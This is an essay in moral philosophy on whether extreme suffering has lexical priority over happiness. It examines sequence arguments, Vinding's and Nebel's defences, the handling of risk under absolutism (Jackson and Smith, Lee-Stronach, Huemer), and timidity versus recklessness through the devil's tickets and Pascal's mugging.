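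The disagreement is therefore about whether love, achievement or bliss belongs on the same scale as torture. Bergman grants that some divine bliss might outrank any amount of ordinary happiness, but denies that this means it could make up for torture. I don't see how the mathematics could settle the disagreement, since both models are consistent.

### Stepping down from agony

Most people who turn down Bergman's deal would still accept a headache in return for a happy year. If happiness can make up for any number of headaches but not for the torture, then no number of headaches can be as bad as the torture. If a billion headaches were at least as bad, any happiness that made up for them would also make up for the torture.

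A commenter raised a version of this point with Bergman, who accepted the consequence. He added that if anything convinced him his whole argument was wrong, it would probably be an argument that enough moderate suffering is worse than intense suffering.

The best-known argument of that kind is the sequence argument. The utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) uses it in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* to defend the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that fifty years of torture for one person would be better than an unfathomable number of people each getting a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye.

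It is surely worse for 100 people to boil in water at 199.99 degrees than for one person to boil at 200 degrees, and worse again for 10,000 people to boil at 199.98. After 16,000 such steps, there are 10^32,000 people in water at 40 degrees, which is only mildly uncomfortable. If every step makes things worse, the last situation is worse than the first.

The argument assumes transitivity and that making a pain slightly milder while greatly increasing the number of victims always makes things worse. A few philosophers reject transitivity, but Bentham's Bulldog cites an argument by Theron Pummer that rejecting it isn't enough. Even without transitivity, there would have to be a pain that could outweigh the torture if enough people had it, and a slightly milder one that couldn't, no matter how many people had it.

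Someone with a lexical view will normally reject the second assumption. They must then say that at some stage no number of people in slightly cooler water is as bad as one person in the hotter water. Bentham's Bulldog makes this harder to defend by varying the duration as well. The argument starts with a ten-minute pain and repeatedly shortens it by one second while giving it to 100,000 times as many people, until everyone has the pain for only a second. Each one-second pain is then replaced with a ten-minute pain that is very slightly less intense. A defender of the lexical view has to object either to cutting a single second or to swapping one second of pain for ten minutes of pain that feels almost the same.

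### How far Bergman gave ground

Two commenters used similar cases against Bergman. One asked him to compare the worst suffering that happiness can outweigh with the mildest suffering that it can't. Suppose a good world, G, just makes up for the first. Bergman has to prefer the first suffering plus G to the second, slightly worse suffering plus a world a trillion times better than G. The better world could even be one where vast numbers of people live long lives instead of dying young.

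Another commenter objected that there may be no "worst suffering that happiness can outweigh", just as there is no largest number below 5. That is true of Bergman's curve, but it doesn't help him much because, as the critic replied, we can still choose two fires whose temperatures differ by a tiny amount, with one on each side of the threshold.

The second case compares two worlds:

- In one, somebody suffers seventy years of torture that nothing can outweigh. A trillion people and a trillion pigs then live happily.
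- In the other, the torture is an hour shorter. A trillion people and a trillion pigs then live in suffering just below the threshold.

Bergman's view seems to favour the second world, because it contains an hour less of the suffering that takes priority.

At first he gave three possible answers. He was less confident about trading one kind of suffering for another than about trading torture for happiness, so the first world might be better under an improved version of his theory. Or the ideal egoist might choose the first world, in which case he would agree with her. Or the second world might really be better, because suffering just below the threshold feels radically different from suffering above it.

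After more thought, Bergman moved away from the first two answers. The remaining one works only if a small physical change, such as a slightly cooler fire, makes an enormous difference to how the suffering feels. He thought this was possible, but tentatively conceded that if small physical changes make only small differences, his claim that some suffering is beyond compensation is more or less disproved. By then he was noticeably closer to thinking the claim was wrong, though not fully convinced, and his logical point about utilitarianism was unaffected.

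### Looking for a jump in experience

Elif, a commenter on the dust-speck article, tried to find such a jump in physiology. Certain heat receptors open at about 44°C, and Elif argued that the brain sorts pain into a few distinct levels of urgency rather than registering it on a continuous scale. Elif proposed five levels, from pain that is easy to ignore to pain that overwhelms the self completely, which begins above 53°C. On this view, people will accept pain at the lower levels for a reward, but at the highest level no self remains to make the trade, and no amount of pain at one level is as bad as any pain at the next level up.

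Elif also held that a pain can rise to a higher level if it lasts long enough. Another commenter accepted this and used it to pose a hard case. Suppose the pain of holding a hand in 53°C water reaches the highest level after exactly one minute. Elif's view then implies that sparing one person 60.1 seconds in the water should take priority over sparing all eight billion people on Earth 59.9 seconds each. Elif was still thinking about this case when the exchange ended.

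The receptors may not provide the right kind of jump anyway. Heating water can make it intolerable quite suddenly, because the receptors hardly respond below a certain temperature. But above that temperature, the number of active receptors and their firing rate can still increase gradually, and so can the suffering.

Elif's critic also had to accept something strange. Elif described two worlds. In the first, an unimaginably large number of people suffer extremely, while infinitely many others have lives barely better than nothing. In the second, the same unimaginably large number of people live in extreme bliss and nobody suffers. The critic preferred the first, because small amounts of welfare add up. Many people will find that at least as hard to believe as anything a lexical view implies.

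Magnus Vinding, who has written several defences of lexical views for the Center for Reducing Suffering, thinks part of the difficulty comes from talking about temperatures. *Clarifying lexical thresholds* (Vinding, 2020) describes a sequence that starts with burning at 500°C for a day, continues with ten days at 490°C, and ends with 10^45 days at 50°C. A person exposed to 50°C for long enough would end up in agony, so someone with a lexical view can agree that the last stage is worse than the first, even though it sounds like a very long period of being uncomfortably hot.

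That is a good answer to sequences that lengthen one person's exposure, but not to sequences that add more people, because each person can get out of the water before mild discomfort turns into anything worse.

### Thresholds without a sharp break

Defenders can also accept that there is a line and argue that it isn't so strange. Vinding (2022), in *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering*, points out that almost everyone already accepts one such line. No number of neutral moments is as bad as one slightly unpleasant moment, however slight the unpleasantness. The philosopher Justin Klocksiem draws another line between discomfort and genuine pain. Vinding suggests thinking of crossing this line as a first small step into a new dimension of badness, perhaps when a different brain circuit becomes active.

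The comparison has limits. Neutral moments can't add up to anything bad because none of them is bad at all, whereas each discomfort already is. And if pain begins with a tiny step into a new dimension, it is hard to see why that tiny step should matter more than everything in the old one.

Vinding also considers views with no sharp line. On one of them, each additional mild pain adds less badness than the one before. If the first adds 1, the next ½, the next ¼ and so on, the total never reaches 2, so a torture with a badness of 3 is worse than any number of mild pains. Bentham's Bulldog objects that a speck in my eye shouldn't matter less because people in distant galaxies have specks in theirs, which is the same worry as the one about the ancient Egyptians. Vinding replies that the badness might shrink only when we compare mild pains with more intense ones, and add up normally when we compare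 mild pains with each other.

Vinding finds it more plausible that lexical priority comes in degrees, an idea he takes from the philosopher Simon Knutsson. In a series of 101 states of suffering, each slightly milder than the one before, it might be true to degree 0.01 that each state is lexically worse than the next. If these degrees add up, it is fully true that the first state is lexically worse than the last, although no single step makes much difference.

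This describes gradual change better than a single cut-off does, but it doesn't yet determine what we should choose. Suppose we can spare either one person the first state or a billion people the fifty-first, and the first is lexically worse to degree 0.5. We need a rule for turning that 0.5 into a decision, and a rule that gives priority to preventing the worse state whenever the degree is above one half would bring back the sharp line.

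Nebel answers the sequence argument with two ideas. First, he rejects completeness, so he can deny that any stage is infinitely worse than the next. There must still be a stage where no number of slightly milder cases is worse than a single case at that stage, but the two may be impossible to rank against each other. Second, he thinks the location of this stage is vague, just as it is vague how many grains of sand make a heap.

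Nebel argues that ordinary utilitarians have a similar problem. If a row of lives runs from excellent to horrible, each with one nanosecond less of mild pleasure than the one before, then somewhere a life worth living must stand next to one that isn't. Any number of lives like the first is then better than any number like the second.

Bentham's Bulldog doubts that it could ever be vague whether something is infinitely bad. Nebel can reply that we often give great moral weight to vague conditions, such as whether a patient's consent was informed. Nebel's comparison with ordinary utilitarianism is less convincing. In the row of lives, the lives on either side of the line both have a value of almost exactly zero, so misplacing the line slightly barely changes how good we think each life is. Slightly misplacing a lexical threshold, however, could mean ignoring the suffering of a billion people.

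### How high to set the threshold

People who accept a severity threshold disagree about where it lies. Klocksiem sets it low, between discomfort and genuine pain. Vinding (2020) discusses a higher one, at suffering so unbearable that the sufferer cannot consent to it. Whether pain reaches that point depends on its intensity, its duration and the person, so pain that is bearable for an hour may cross the line after a day. Bergman uses cluster headaches as an example of what might count, but he doesn't claim to know the exact level. He first thought that nothing could compensate for even the briefest moment above the threshold, but later became unsure about microseconds.

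A low threshold makes the view hard to distinguish from caring only about suffering. If no amount of happiness can compensate for a broken hip, then preventing one broken hip takes priority over all the happiness that anyone could ever have. A high threshold, however, permits terrible suffering that falls just below it. In *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, Max Alexander imagines a mugger who threatens to cause one person extreme suffering unless you make a million people suffer almost as badly. If you agree, the mugger asks for ten more victims, and then ten more. On this view, you can never refuse as long as you are sure that agreeing will prevent the extreme suffering.

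We could avoid the mugger by applying the threshold to the total amount of suffering rather than to its intensity, so that enough lesser suffering also counts as extreme. Max Alexander argues that this makes the view absurdly sensitive. When the total is just below the threshold, preventing one more person from stepping on a piece of Lego would matter more than giving billions of people the greatest joy imaginable. Suffering in the distant past, or on another planet, might already have taken the total past the threshold.

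Bergman replied briefly to the mugger case. He denied that the million victims add up to more suffering in the sense that matters, since that is the point in dispute. He also compared reducing extreme suffering to starting at 1 and subtracting ⅓, then ⅑, then 1/27 and so on, where the total keeps falling but never reaches 0.2. He suggested that extreme suffering could likewise keep getting milder without ever becoming the kind that happiness can outweigh.

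The reply works only if the steps keep shrinking. A critic can instead lower the water's temperature by a hundredth of a degree each time and reach any lower temperature in a finite number of steps.

The height of the threshold also affects what a lexical view implies about utopia. Mogensen mentions that it could be set at suffering so abysmal that perhaps no one's life will ever reach it. Someone who set it there would still refuse Bergman's deal, which specifies the worst torture imaginable, but they might accept a utopia that included any amount of the torture people have actually suffered.

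## The skier and the avalanche: absolute priorities when the outcome is only possible

A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people, and you can save them only by shooting him. You don't know whether he means to kill them. If he does, you think it is permissible to shoot him in their defence. If he doesn't know they are there, he is innocent too, and you believe it is always wrong to kill an innocent person on purpose, however many lives that would save.

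In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith used this case to challenge moral absolutism, the view that some kinds of action are wrong whatever the consequences. Absolutism gives a clear answer if you are certain about the skier's intentions. But if you are only 96% sure that he is a murderer, it needs an extra rule, and Jackson and Smith could not find a good one.

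People who give extreme suffering absolute priority need such a rule too. Bergman's torture deal involved no risk, but the utopia gamble is risky, as is every real choice. Their position is harder than the absolutist's in one respect, because doing nothing also carries some chance of the worst outcome. On a lexical view about suffering, torture is equally bad whoever causes it. An absolutist who leaves the skier alone, by contrast, has certainly not killed an innocent person, even though ten people die.

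### Three versions of absolute priority

There are at least three ways to turn "hell takes priority over everything else" into a rule for risky choices. We can give hell a value of minus infinity and calculate expected value as usual. We can forbid every option with any chance of hell. Or we can minimise the expected amount of hell before considering anything else, as the two-number rule does.

The three rules lead to the same choice when the safe world has no chance of hell. In reality, every option carries some chance of it, and then the rules can lead to different choices.

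| Chance of hell in the safe world | Chance of hell in the utopia gamble | Minus infinity | Ban on any chance | Smallest expected amount first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 in a million | Safe world | Safe world | Safe world |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 2 | Tie | Neither | Safe world |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million, plus 1 in a trillion | Tie | Neither | Safe world |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million, minus 1 in a trillion | Tie | Neither | Utopia gamble |

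Giving hell infinite negative value makes every risk of hell equally bad, and the ban on risking hell permits nothing. Only the minimising rule gives usable advice, but it lets a one-in-a-trillion difference in the risk of hell override the whole gap between a decent world and utopia. Because the rule picks whichever future has less hell in expectation, it can also require the gamble on utopia, as the last row shows.

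In *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) calls the ties the permissiveness problem and attributes them to the mathematics of infinity, not to the idea of priority. His example is an official who may raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. Passengers would enjoy the higher speed, but she thinks no amount of enjoyment justifies a pedestrian's death. Suppose there is a 5% chance that pedestrians will be careless, which would reduce safety by 1,000 units at the higher limit and 2 at the current one. The expected losses are 50 and 0.1, so she should keep the current limit. If every death counted as minus infinity, the two limits would tie.

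The minimising rule leads to what Lee-Stronach calls the low-risk problem. Suppose that faster cars would make pedestrians much more alert, so that the chance of carelessness is 0.1% at the higher limit and 45% at the current one. The expected losses are now 1 and 0.9 respectively. Under the rule, the official must still keep the current limit, although the higher one would almost certainly do no harm.

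This example is fairly mild, because a loss of 1 is meaningfully worse than a loss of 0.9, and many people without lexical views would side with the pedestrians. The rule would be much harder to defend if the losses were 0.900000000001 and 0.9 and the higher limit made a billion passengers happier.

Lee-Stronach's solution, first published in *Moral priorities under risk* (2017), lets the official ignore a possibility that is far less likely than the most likely alternative, for instance if the odds are worse than 1 to 99. She should choose the cut-off that would produce the most expected value as a general policy, given her limited time and information. In the example, she would then ignore the 0.1% chance and raise the limit.

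But on the example's figures, this makes pedestrians less safe in expectation in order to please passengers, which she wanted to rule out. The justification also depends on human limitations. Lee-Stronach concedes that the low-risk problem might return for agents who could easily take very small probabilities into account.

### Why a ban can't ignore the alternatives

Lee-Stronach proves that if the ban ignores what else is available, it can't be repaired by forbidding only options whose chance of hell is above some limit. He asks for three things from a moral rule. It should forbid some actions that might turn out to be harmless. It should classify every action as permissible or impermissible. And it should never rank an action above one that is sometimes better and never worse.

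Suppose a doctor's rule forbids a drug because it is too dangerous, although it might cure the patient. The only other drug available is certain to kill her. The dangerous drug is sometimes better and never worse, so the doctor should use it. But if the rule ignores the alternatives, it still forbids the drug. The same proof works wherever we set the limit on risk, and whether we measure risk by the probability of harm, the expected number of victims or anything else.

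An absolutist could reply that both drugs are wrong and the doctor is in a tragic dilemma. Lee-Stronach allows for part of this. If someone forces you to play Russian roulette on a stranger with either five or six bullets in the revolver, you wrong the stranger whichever you choose, and you may owe compensation, but you should still choose five. Accepting this means comparing options by how much of the forbidden thing each involves, which replaces the ban with something like the minimising rule.

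### Acceptable risks that add up to an unacceptable one

Michael Huemer thinks that risk gives us a reason to reject lexical priority altogether. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers an action that would do a great deal of good but has some chance of violating an absolute priority. He sees three possible answers:

- The priority applies at any chance above zero. Almost everything has some chance of going terribly wrong, so this would rule out almost everything.
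- The priority applies only when the violation is certain. Almost nothing is certain, so it would never matter.
- The priority applies above some limit between 0 and 100%.

Most people would probably choose a limit. Huemer uses Elizabeth Anscombe's claim that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person to illustrate the problem. He prefers this example to the skier because many absolutists would let you shoot even an innocent skier who was about to kill people.

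In a recent restatement of the argument, he supposes that a court may convict someone only if the chance that they are innocent is no more than 5%. Two defendants each have a 4% chance of being innocent, so the court may convict either one. But the chance that both are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%. If the court convicts both, the chance that it punishes at least one innocent person is 7.84%, which exceeds the limit even though each conviction alone is within it. Philosophers call this the agglomeration problem.

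Huemer thinks this violates a principle he calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong. If it is fine to do A whether or not you do B, and fine to do B whether or not you do A, then it is fine to do both. The principle doesn't cover cases where one act is fine only without the other. For example, a bomb-disposal officer might be able to defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but set it off by cutting both.

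If convictions are like the wires, so that the second is wrong once the court has made the first, a country that applied the 5% limit to its whole justice system would have to close it, because courts convict so many people. Even if we reduced the acceptable chance of innocence for each defendant a thousandfold, to 0.005%, and every defendant were right at that limit, the chance of having convicted at least one innocent person would pass 5% at the 1,026th conviction. After a million convictions, we would expect 50 innocent people to be in prison. If the limit applied to each jury instead, one jury might need 95% certainty and another 99%, just because the second had convicted somebody before.

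One reader of the restatement defended Anscombe by comparing punishment with belief. It would be crazy to believe something you know is false, but you can sensibly accept that some of your beliefs are false without knowing which. In the same way, knowing that the courts have punished some innocent people is different from punishing someone you know is innocent. This seems a fair defence of Anscombe, whose rule concerns what a judge knowingly does to someone. The defence doesn't help with extreme suffering, because a torture victim suffers just as much if nobody knew in advance who she would be.

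### Counting the risk to each person

We could also apply the limit to each individual, as Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch proposed in 2008 on behalf of theories based on individual rights. On this view, each defendant has a right not to face more than a 5% risk of undeserved punishment. The pair is not a person with rights of its own, so convicting both is permissible.

The problem also arises when the risks fall on one person. Lee-Stronach describes a patient who needs three separate treatments. The chance of harm from each is acceptable, but the combined chance is not. The patient's safety would then depend on whether we say the doctor performs one action or three, which seems strange.

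Huemer has a more serious objection. Suppose nobody may face more than a 10% risk of torture. One plan has a 10.1% chance of getting a single person tortured. Another picks one of ten groups at random, each with a million members, and tortures everyone in it. The limit rules out the first plan but allows the second, because each of the ten million people faces a risk of exactly 10%, even though it is certain that a million of them will be tortured. Anyone who cares about preventing torture would surely prefer the first plan.

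Lee-Stronach replies that the agglomeration problem comes from describing the choice ambiguously. A moral theory has to be clear about whether it applies to the risk to particular people or the risk that anyone will be harmed. Once this is clear, we can list the possibilities, drop the ones that are too unlikely, and get a single consistent answer.

Suppose we ignore any possibility in the two defendants' case that is less than a twentieth as likely as the most likely one. If we list the possibilities separately, "only the first is innocent" has a probability of 3.84%, which is 1/24 of the 92.16% chance that both are guilty, so we ignore it. We ignore "only the second is innocent" for the same reason. The chance that both are innocent is even smaller, so we ignore that too, leaving no risk to consider. But if we list "at least one is innocent" as a single possibility, it is about 1/12 as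 likely as "both are guilty", and we have to take it into account.

The answer is consistent once we choose whether to describe the risks separately or together, but it depends on that choice. Someone who wants to prevent torture cares whether anyone is tortured, which is a reason to treat the risks as one combined possibility. The limit then applies to the total risk, and enough harmless-looking actions will together exceed it.

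Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute priority. If certainly violating a right has a large but finite weight *W*, a chance *p* of violating it has a weight of *p* × *W*. Two 4% risks then weigh exactly twice as much as one, and there is no threshold for them to cross. However, the minimising rule also avoids the agglomeration problem, because expected amounts of torture add up too. Huemer's list of three answers doesn't clearly separate this rule from a ban on all risk. He objects that a ban would stop us doing anything, but this doesn't apply to the minimising rule, whose real problem is that it gives enormous importance to tiny differences.

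### Absolute priority with finite numbers

*Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) argues that an absolutist can keep ordinary expected utility theory. Many people think we should save a life rather than prevent mild headaches, however many there are. In a thesis, Lee-Stronach shows how to represent this view without using infinite values or giving each outcome a second number. For example, saving a life could be worth 10 units, while each additional headache prevented adds less than the one before, shrinking fast enough that the total never reaches 10.

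If both charities are certain to succeed, we should always save the life. But suppose the life-saving charity has only a 1% chance of working, and the headache charity will certainly cure enough headaches to be worth 5. The expected values are 0.1 and 5, so we should cure the headaches. This avoids the low-risk problem, because a tiny chance of saving a life no longer outweighs everything else.

On this approach, a person can refuse seventy years of torture for any amount of bliss and still accept nearly even odds of hell. Suppose that no amount of happiness can be worth more than 1,000, and hell is worth −1,001. Then no amount of happiness makes up for hell, as Bergman says. Yet if utopia is worth close to 1,000 and a safe world is worth 10, the gamble has the higher expected value as long as the chance of hell is below about 49%. A larger finite *H* would only make the person demand better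 odds.

The approach also has a version of the agglomeration problem. Suppose you give $1,000 to cure headaches and then receive another $1,000. If the headaches you have already cured count, curing more adds very little, and you should now support the life-saving charity. If the count starts again with each choice, you should give to the headache charity a second time. But then you could do more good by splitting one donation into monthly instalments, even if the instalments cured exactly the same headaches. Lazar and Lee-Stronach's defence therefore needs a principled account of when to judge actions separately and when together.

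### From a tiny chance to a certain victim

Bergman accepts the low-risk problem. He thinks we should pursue any reduction in the probability of extreme suffering, however small, and says he reached this view after trying and failing to talk himself out of it. He asks us to compare two packages:

- a 1-in-10-billion chance of a lifetime of extreme torture, along with one guaranteed blissful life
- one certain lifetime of extreme torture, along with 10 billion blissful lives

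The second package is the first multiplied by 10 billion. Bergman holds that one is good if and only if the other is. He thinks nobody should create the second, and concludes that nobody should create the first. The small probability only makes it harder to see what we would be agreeing to.

The multiplication can be split into two steps. The first goes from one person's gamble to the same gamble for 10 billion people. The second replaces all those gambles with their average result, which is one torture victim. But if the gambles are independent, there is about a 37% chance that nobody is tortured, a 37% chance of exactly one victim, and a 26% chance of two or more.

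On Bergman's view, both steps are valid. If we score the first package as (−1/10 billion, 1), multiplying by 10 billion gives (−1, 10 billion), and the first number is negative in both cases. Ordinary expected value supports the equivalence too. But someone who caps the total value of happiness can reject the first step. Suppose torture is worth −10, one blissful life is worth 1, and any number of blissful lives together is worth less than 9. The first package is then worth almost exactly 1, and the second is worth less than −1. Someone who ignores tiny chances can also accept the first package and reject the second.

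The equivalence therefore won't persuade people who doubt that tiny probabilities should count in exact proportion to their size. It also supports the opposite conclusion just as well, since anyone who feels sure that a 1-in-10-billion risk of torture is worth taking for a blissful life can conclude that 10 billion such lives justify one torture victim.

Bergman adds that tiny chances may correspond to real victims. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every physically possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, so someone may actually experience the unlikely torture. But then there are torture victims in some branch whatever we choose. We would still need to compare how much of reality each choice affects, and to ask again whether one part in a trillion can override everything else.

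### A ladder made of probabilities

A commenter used risk to argue against Bergman's view. The argument starts with a world that is good overall, where some people suffer pain just mild enough for happiness to outweigh, and others are happy enough to outweigh it. The first step raises the chance that the pain will be slightly worse, just past the severity threshold, from zero to 0.1%, and in return makes the happy people's lives a thousand times better. That looks like an improvement. After 1,000 such steps, the worse pain is certain. If every step was an improvement, the final world is better than the first, which was already good, so happiness has outweighed a pain that no amount of happiness was supposed to outweigh.

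Bergman answered a similar argument about certain outcomes by suggesting that experience might change drastically at the threshold, even if its physical cause barely changes. That reply doesn't help here because, however different the two pains feel, we can make each change in probability as small as we like by using more steps.

Someone who follows the minimising rule has to say that every step makes things worse. This is consistent, and she doesn't have to explain why one step is special. Someone who adds a probability threshold does have to explain this, because she counts the early steps as improvements until one pushes the chance over the limit, and then says no gain is large enough to justify it.

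The ladder assumes that a big enough benefit can compensate for a tiny extra risk of extreme suffering, which people who refuse the utopia gamble deny. But it makes their denial harder to accept, because they have to refuse the extra risk even when the extreme suffering would replace suffering that is almost as bad, and when the benefit goes to people who would otherwise die young.

### Ice cream, art schools and insects

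The same commenter pointed out that, under the minimising rule, someone buying ice cream should first work out whether chocolate or vanilla leads to less extreme suffering in expectation. Which flavour they prefer matters only if the expected suffering is exactly the same for both.

Huemer makes a similar complaint about charity. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that no amount of lesser goods could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Anyone might produce a masterpiece if we paid for enough training, though most people's chances are tiny. Huemer argues that if masterpieces have absolute priority, all charitable donations should therefore go to art and none to people whose lives are barely worth living. By the same reasoning, if preventing extreme suffering had absolute priority, all donations should go to that.

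In *Lexical priority to extreme suffering*, Vinding (2022) argues that giving absolute priority to preventing extreme suffering would not lead to a narrow set of activities. A society that wanted to prevent as much of it as possible would need mathematicians, sociologists, activists and politicians. It would also have to cooperate better and learn which problems were worst. As it put more money into the most promising causes, others would become more urgent.

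Vinding also thinks that someone with a lexical view has practical reasons to care about suffering that looks mild. A depressed person may be in agony but show few signs of it, and we know much less about fish or insects. Suppose we can help either a billion small animals that each have a 10% chance of being capable of extreme suffering, or a million larger ones that each have a 51% chance. The expected number of animals capable of it is 100 million in the first group and 510,000 in the second, so Vinding would help the smaller animals, even though any one of them probably can't suffer in this way.

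This is a good answer to the worry that everyone would have to do the same job. It doesn't fully answer the ice-cream objection, because all these activities would be worthwhile mainly as ways to prevent extreme suffering. Vinding notes that a lexical view could give equal priority to other bads, such as premature death or rights violations. That would broaden what the view prioritizes, but pleasure would still hardly ever affect a decision.

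Nobody can tell whether choosing chocolate or vanilla leads to more torture. Another commenter on Bergman's argument suggested that if our probabilities are ranges instead of exact numbers, the two options may be impossible to rank on extreme suffering, and we could then choose based on lesser goods. This avoids absurd calculations about dessert, but someone whose estimates of the chance of hell are vague enough to overlap might also have to decide about utopia based on lesser goods.

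### The risks people actually take

Driving to a restaurant and crossing the street for a $10 bill both carry a small risk of agony. If it is reasonable to do these things, it is hard to see how avoiding extreme suffering could have absolute priority over ordinary pleasures.

Someone could correctly reply that staying at home is risky too, and that the minimising rule requires us to compare the risks, not to avoid them all. But hardly anyone makes that comparison before going out for dinner, and most people would still go if they learned that driving was slightly more dangerous than staying at home.

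In an online discussion of the objection, a defender of lexical views suggested instead that perhaps very few of the pains people knowingly risk reach the severity threshold. People who put up with electric shocks, dangerous jobs or labour pains rarely beg anyone to kill them.

The critic in the discussion replied that soldiers sometimes burn to death in tanks, and cited an account of a crew who had all agreed to shoot themselves if they were trapped in a fire. The critic added that some women in labour say they want to die, and that people in agony may see no point in begging for death because a doctor would refuse. The defender conceded having dismissed very painful deaths too quickly, and roughly estimated the risk in the most dangerous jobs in the United States. If unbearable pain is about as likely as a fatal accident, the risk is around 1 in 5,000 a year, or 0.4% over twenty years.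 People accept that risk for a salary, although it is far higher than the chances of hell that a strict refuser would turn down.

The defender could set the threshold higher, for instance at prolonged torture. Ordinary activities would then carry a much smaller risk of crossing it, but not zero, since going out in the evening slightly raises the chance of being kidnapped. Under the minimising rule, avoiding even that small increase would take priority over the evening's pleasure.

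The fact that people take these risks doesn't prove that the risks are worth taking. Bergman could say that we all mistakenly round tiny chances down to zero, while his critics could say that people are mistaken about what they claim they would refuse. The critic in the online discussion noted that some survey respondents also say they would rather have $1,000 than a 15% chance of $1 million, a preference that is hard to defend.

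However, Bergman's equivalence makes ordinary risks especially awkward for him. Suppose an evening out adds a 1-in-10-billion chance of being tortured. If going out is reasonable, his equivalence implies that it is also acceptable for one person to be tortured so that 10 billion people can have a pleasant evening. Most people would find that conclusion appalling, but Bergman can avoid it only by saying that each of the 10 billion should have stayed at home.

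## The devil's tickets and Pascal's mugger: the price of accepting every good bet

Someone who decides by expected value can accept ordinary risks, such as going out for the evening, and she takes the utopia gamble once the chance of hell is small enough. But the same rule also requires her to accept some bets that look terrible. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with a story about a deathbed.

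You are about to die, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999. If it fails, you die that night. You accept, and he keeps making offers. Each new ticket gives ten times as many happy years as the last, with 99.9% of the previous ticket's chance of working.

| Trades made | Happy years | Chance that the ticket works |
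| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Every trade multiplies the expected number of happy years by 9.99, so if you maximize expected value, you never stop trading. After 50,000 trades you will almost certainly die that night, although you could have stopped at the tenth with a 99% chance of ten billion years.

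### Why no trade is the obvious place to stop

Stopping at the tenth ticket seems hard to defend, because the eleventh offers 100 billion years at 98.9% instead of ten billion at 99.0%. If 100 billion isn't enough, the devil can offer 10^100 years for the same small drop in probability. Someone who refuses every such offer has to hold that no number of years would make up for that drop.

Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. A timid theory holds that for any drop in probability, however small, there is a point beyond which no increase in the prize can make up for it. The opposite is recklessness, the view that any chance above zero is better than any sure good if the prize is large enough.

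On any theory that isn't timid, some prize is always large enough to make the next trade an improvement. With enough trades, the chance of winning falls from certainty to any level above zero. If each ticket is better than the one before, transitivity implies that the last is better than the first, which is the reckless view. So we have to be timid, be reckless or give up transitivity. Giving up transitivity lets us approve of every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last, but these preferences are circular, like those of the professor who paid $60 to end up with the original contract.

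The argument resembles the one that moved from boiling water to mild warmth in tiny steps. In that case, a defender of a lexical view could look for a sudden change in how the pain feels, but no natural line divides high probabilities from low ones. We also can't escape the argument by making the drops smaller and smaller, so that the chance approaches 50% without ever falling below it. Once the chance is close to 50%, one slight drop takes it to exactly 50% and another takes it lower.

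The only line that isn't arbitrary is between no chance and any chance at all, and the person who refuses the utopia gamble at any odds draws her line there.

### The same tickets with years of torture

Now suppose the tickets are for torture. The first gives one year for certain, the next gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, and so on. Each seems worse than the one before, because it carries almost the same chance of ten times as much torture. By transitivity, the last ticket is worse than the first, so you should choose a certain year of torture over a chance of less than 1 in 10^21 of a far longer torture.

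Beckstead and Thomas call this negative recklessness, and Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) calls it negative fanaticism. Russell describes a milder, more familiar case in which a woman with a slight cough misses her mother's birthday because she might give her grandfather COVID-19. She probably disappoints her mother for nothing, but she may still be right to stay at home.

Anyone who avoids negative recklessness must be negatively timid at some point. For example, someone facing a 50% chance of 10^50,000 years of torture might refuse to shorten the torture to a trillion years because doing so would raise the chance to 50.05%.

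The person who refuses the utopia gamble is timid about gains when the alternative is hell. If we measure each outcome by how much better it is than hell, the safe world is a certain good, and the gamble offers a larger good with a probability slightly below 100%. She refuses the gamble no matter how large that good is or how small the drop in probability.

But she needn't be timid about the devil's original tickets. They risk only an early death, and if that death is painless, the two-number rule gives every ticket the same score for torture and ranks them by expected happiness. Someone who follows the rule would therefore refuse utopia if it came with a 1-in-a-trillion chance of hell, but would make all 50,000 trades with the devil.

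She is reckless about losses if hells can get worse without limit. If she minimises expected torture, she accepts one year of torture for sure to avoid a 1-in-a-trillion chance of two trillion years of it.

### Pascal's mugger

The best-known version of the problem replaces the devil with a mugger. In the dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun stops the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal in an alley. He asks for Pascal's wallet and offers to return tomorrow with a large multiple of its contents. Pascal thinks there might be a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting back 100 livres, but a much lower chance of getting 20,000.

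The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has them and would keep a promise to use them. The wallet's contents are worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation. Pascal puts no limit on the value of happy days and can't find a mistake in the arithmetic. He also can't reject the offer by appealing to the paradoxes of infinity, because the reward is finite, so he hands over the wallet.

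Pascal's remark about the 20,000 livres suggests that the more someone promises, the less we should believe them. But this justifies keeping the wallet only if the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem in the 2007 blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, gave a reason to doubt that it does. Common formal versions of Occam's razor assign higher probabilities to hypotheses with shorter descriptions, and a short description can specify an enormous number. In the notation he uses, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion. Adding one more arrow gives 3↑↑↑3, a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion 3s.

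In Yudkowsky's version, which LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging* quotes, the mugger wants five dollars and threatens to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. If he threatened torture instead, one victim, at any probability above zero, would be enough to persuade someone who gives preventing torture absolute priority. She could still keep her money if paying would lead to just as much torture, perhaps by encouraging other muggers. But her decision would then depend on comparing two tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate.

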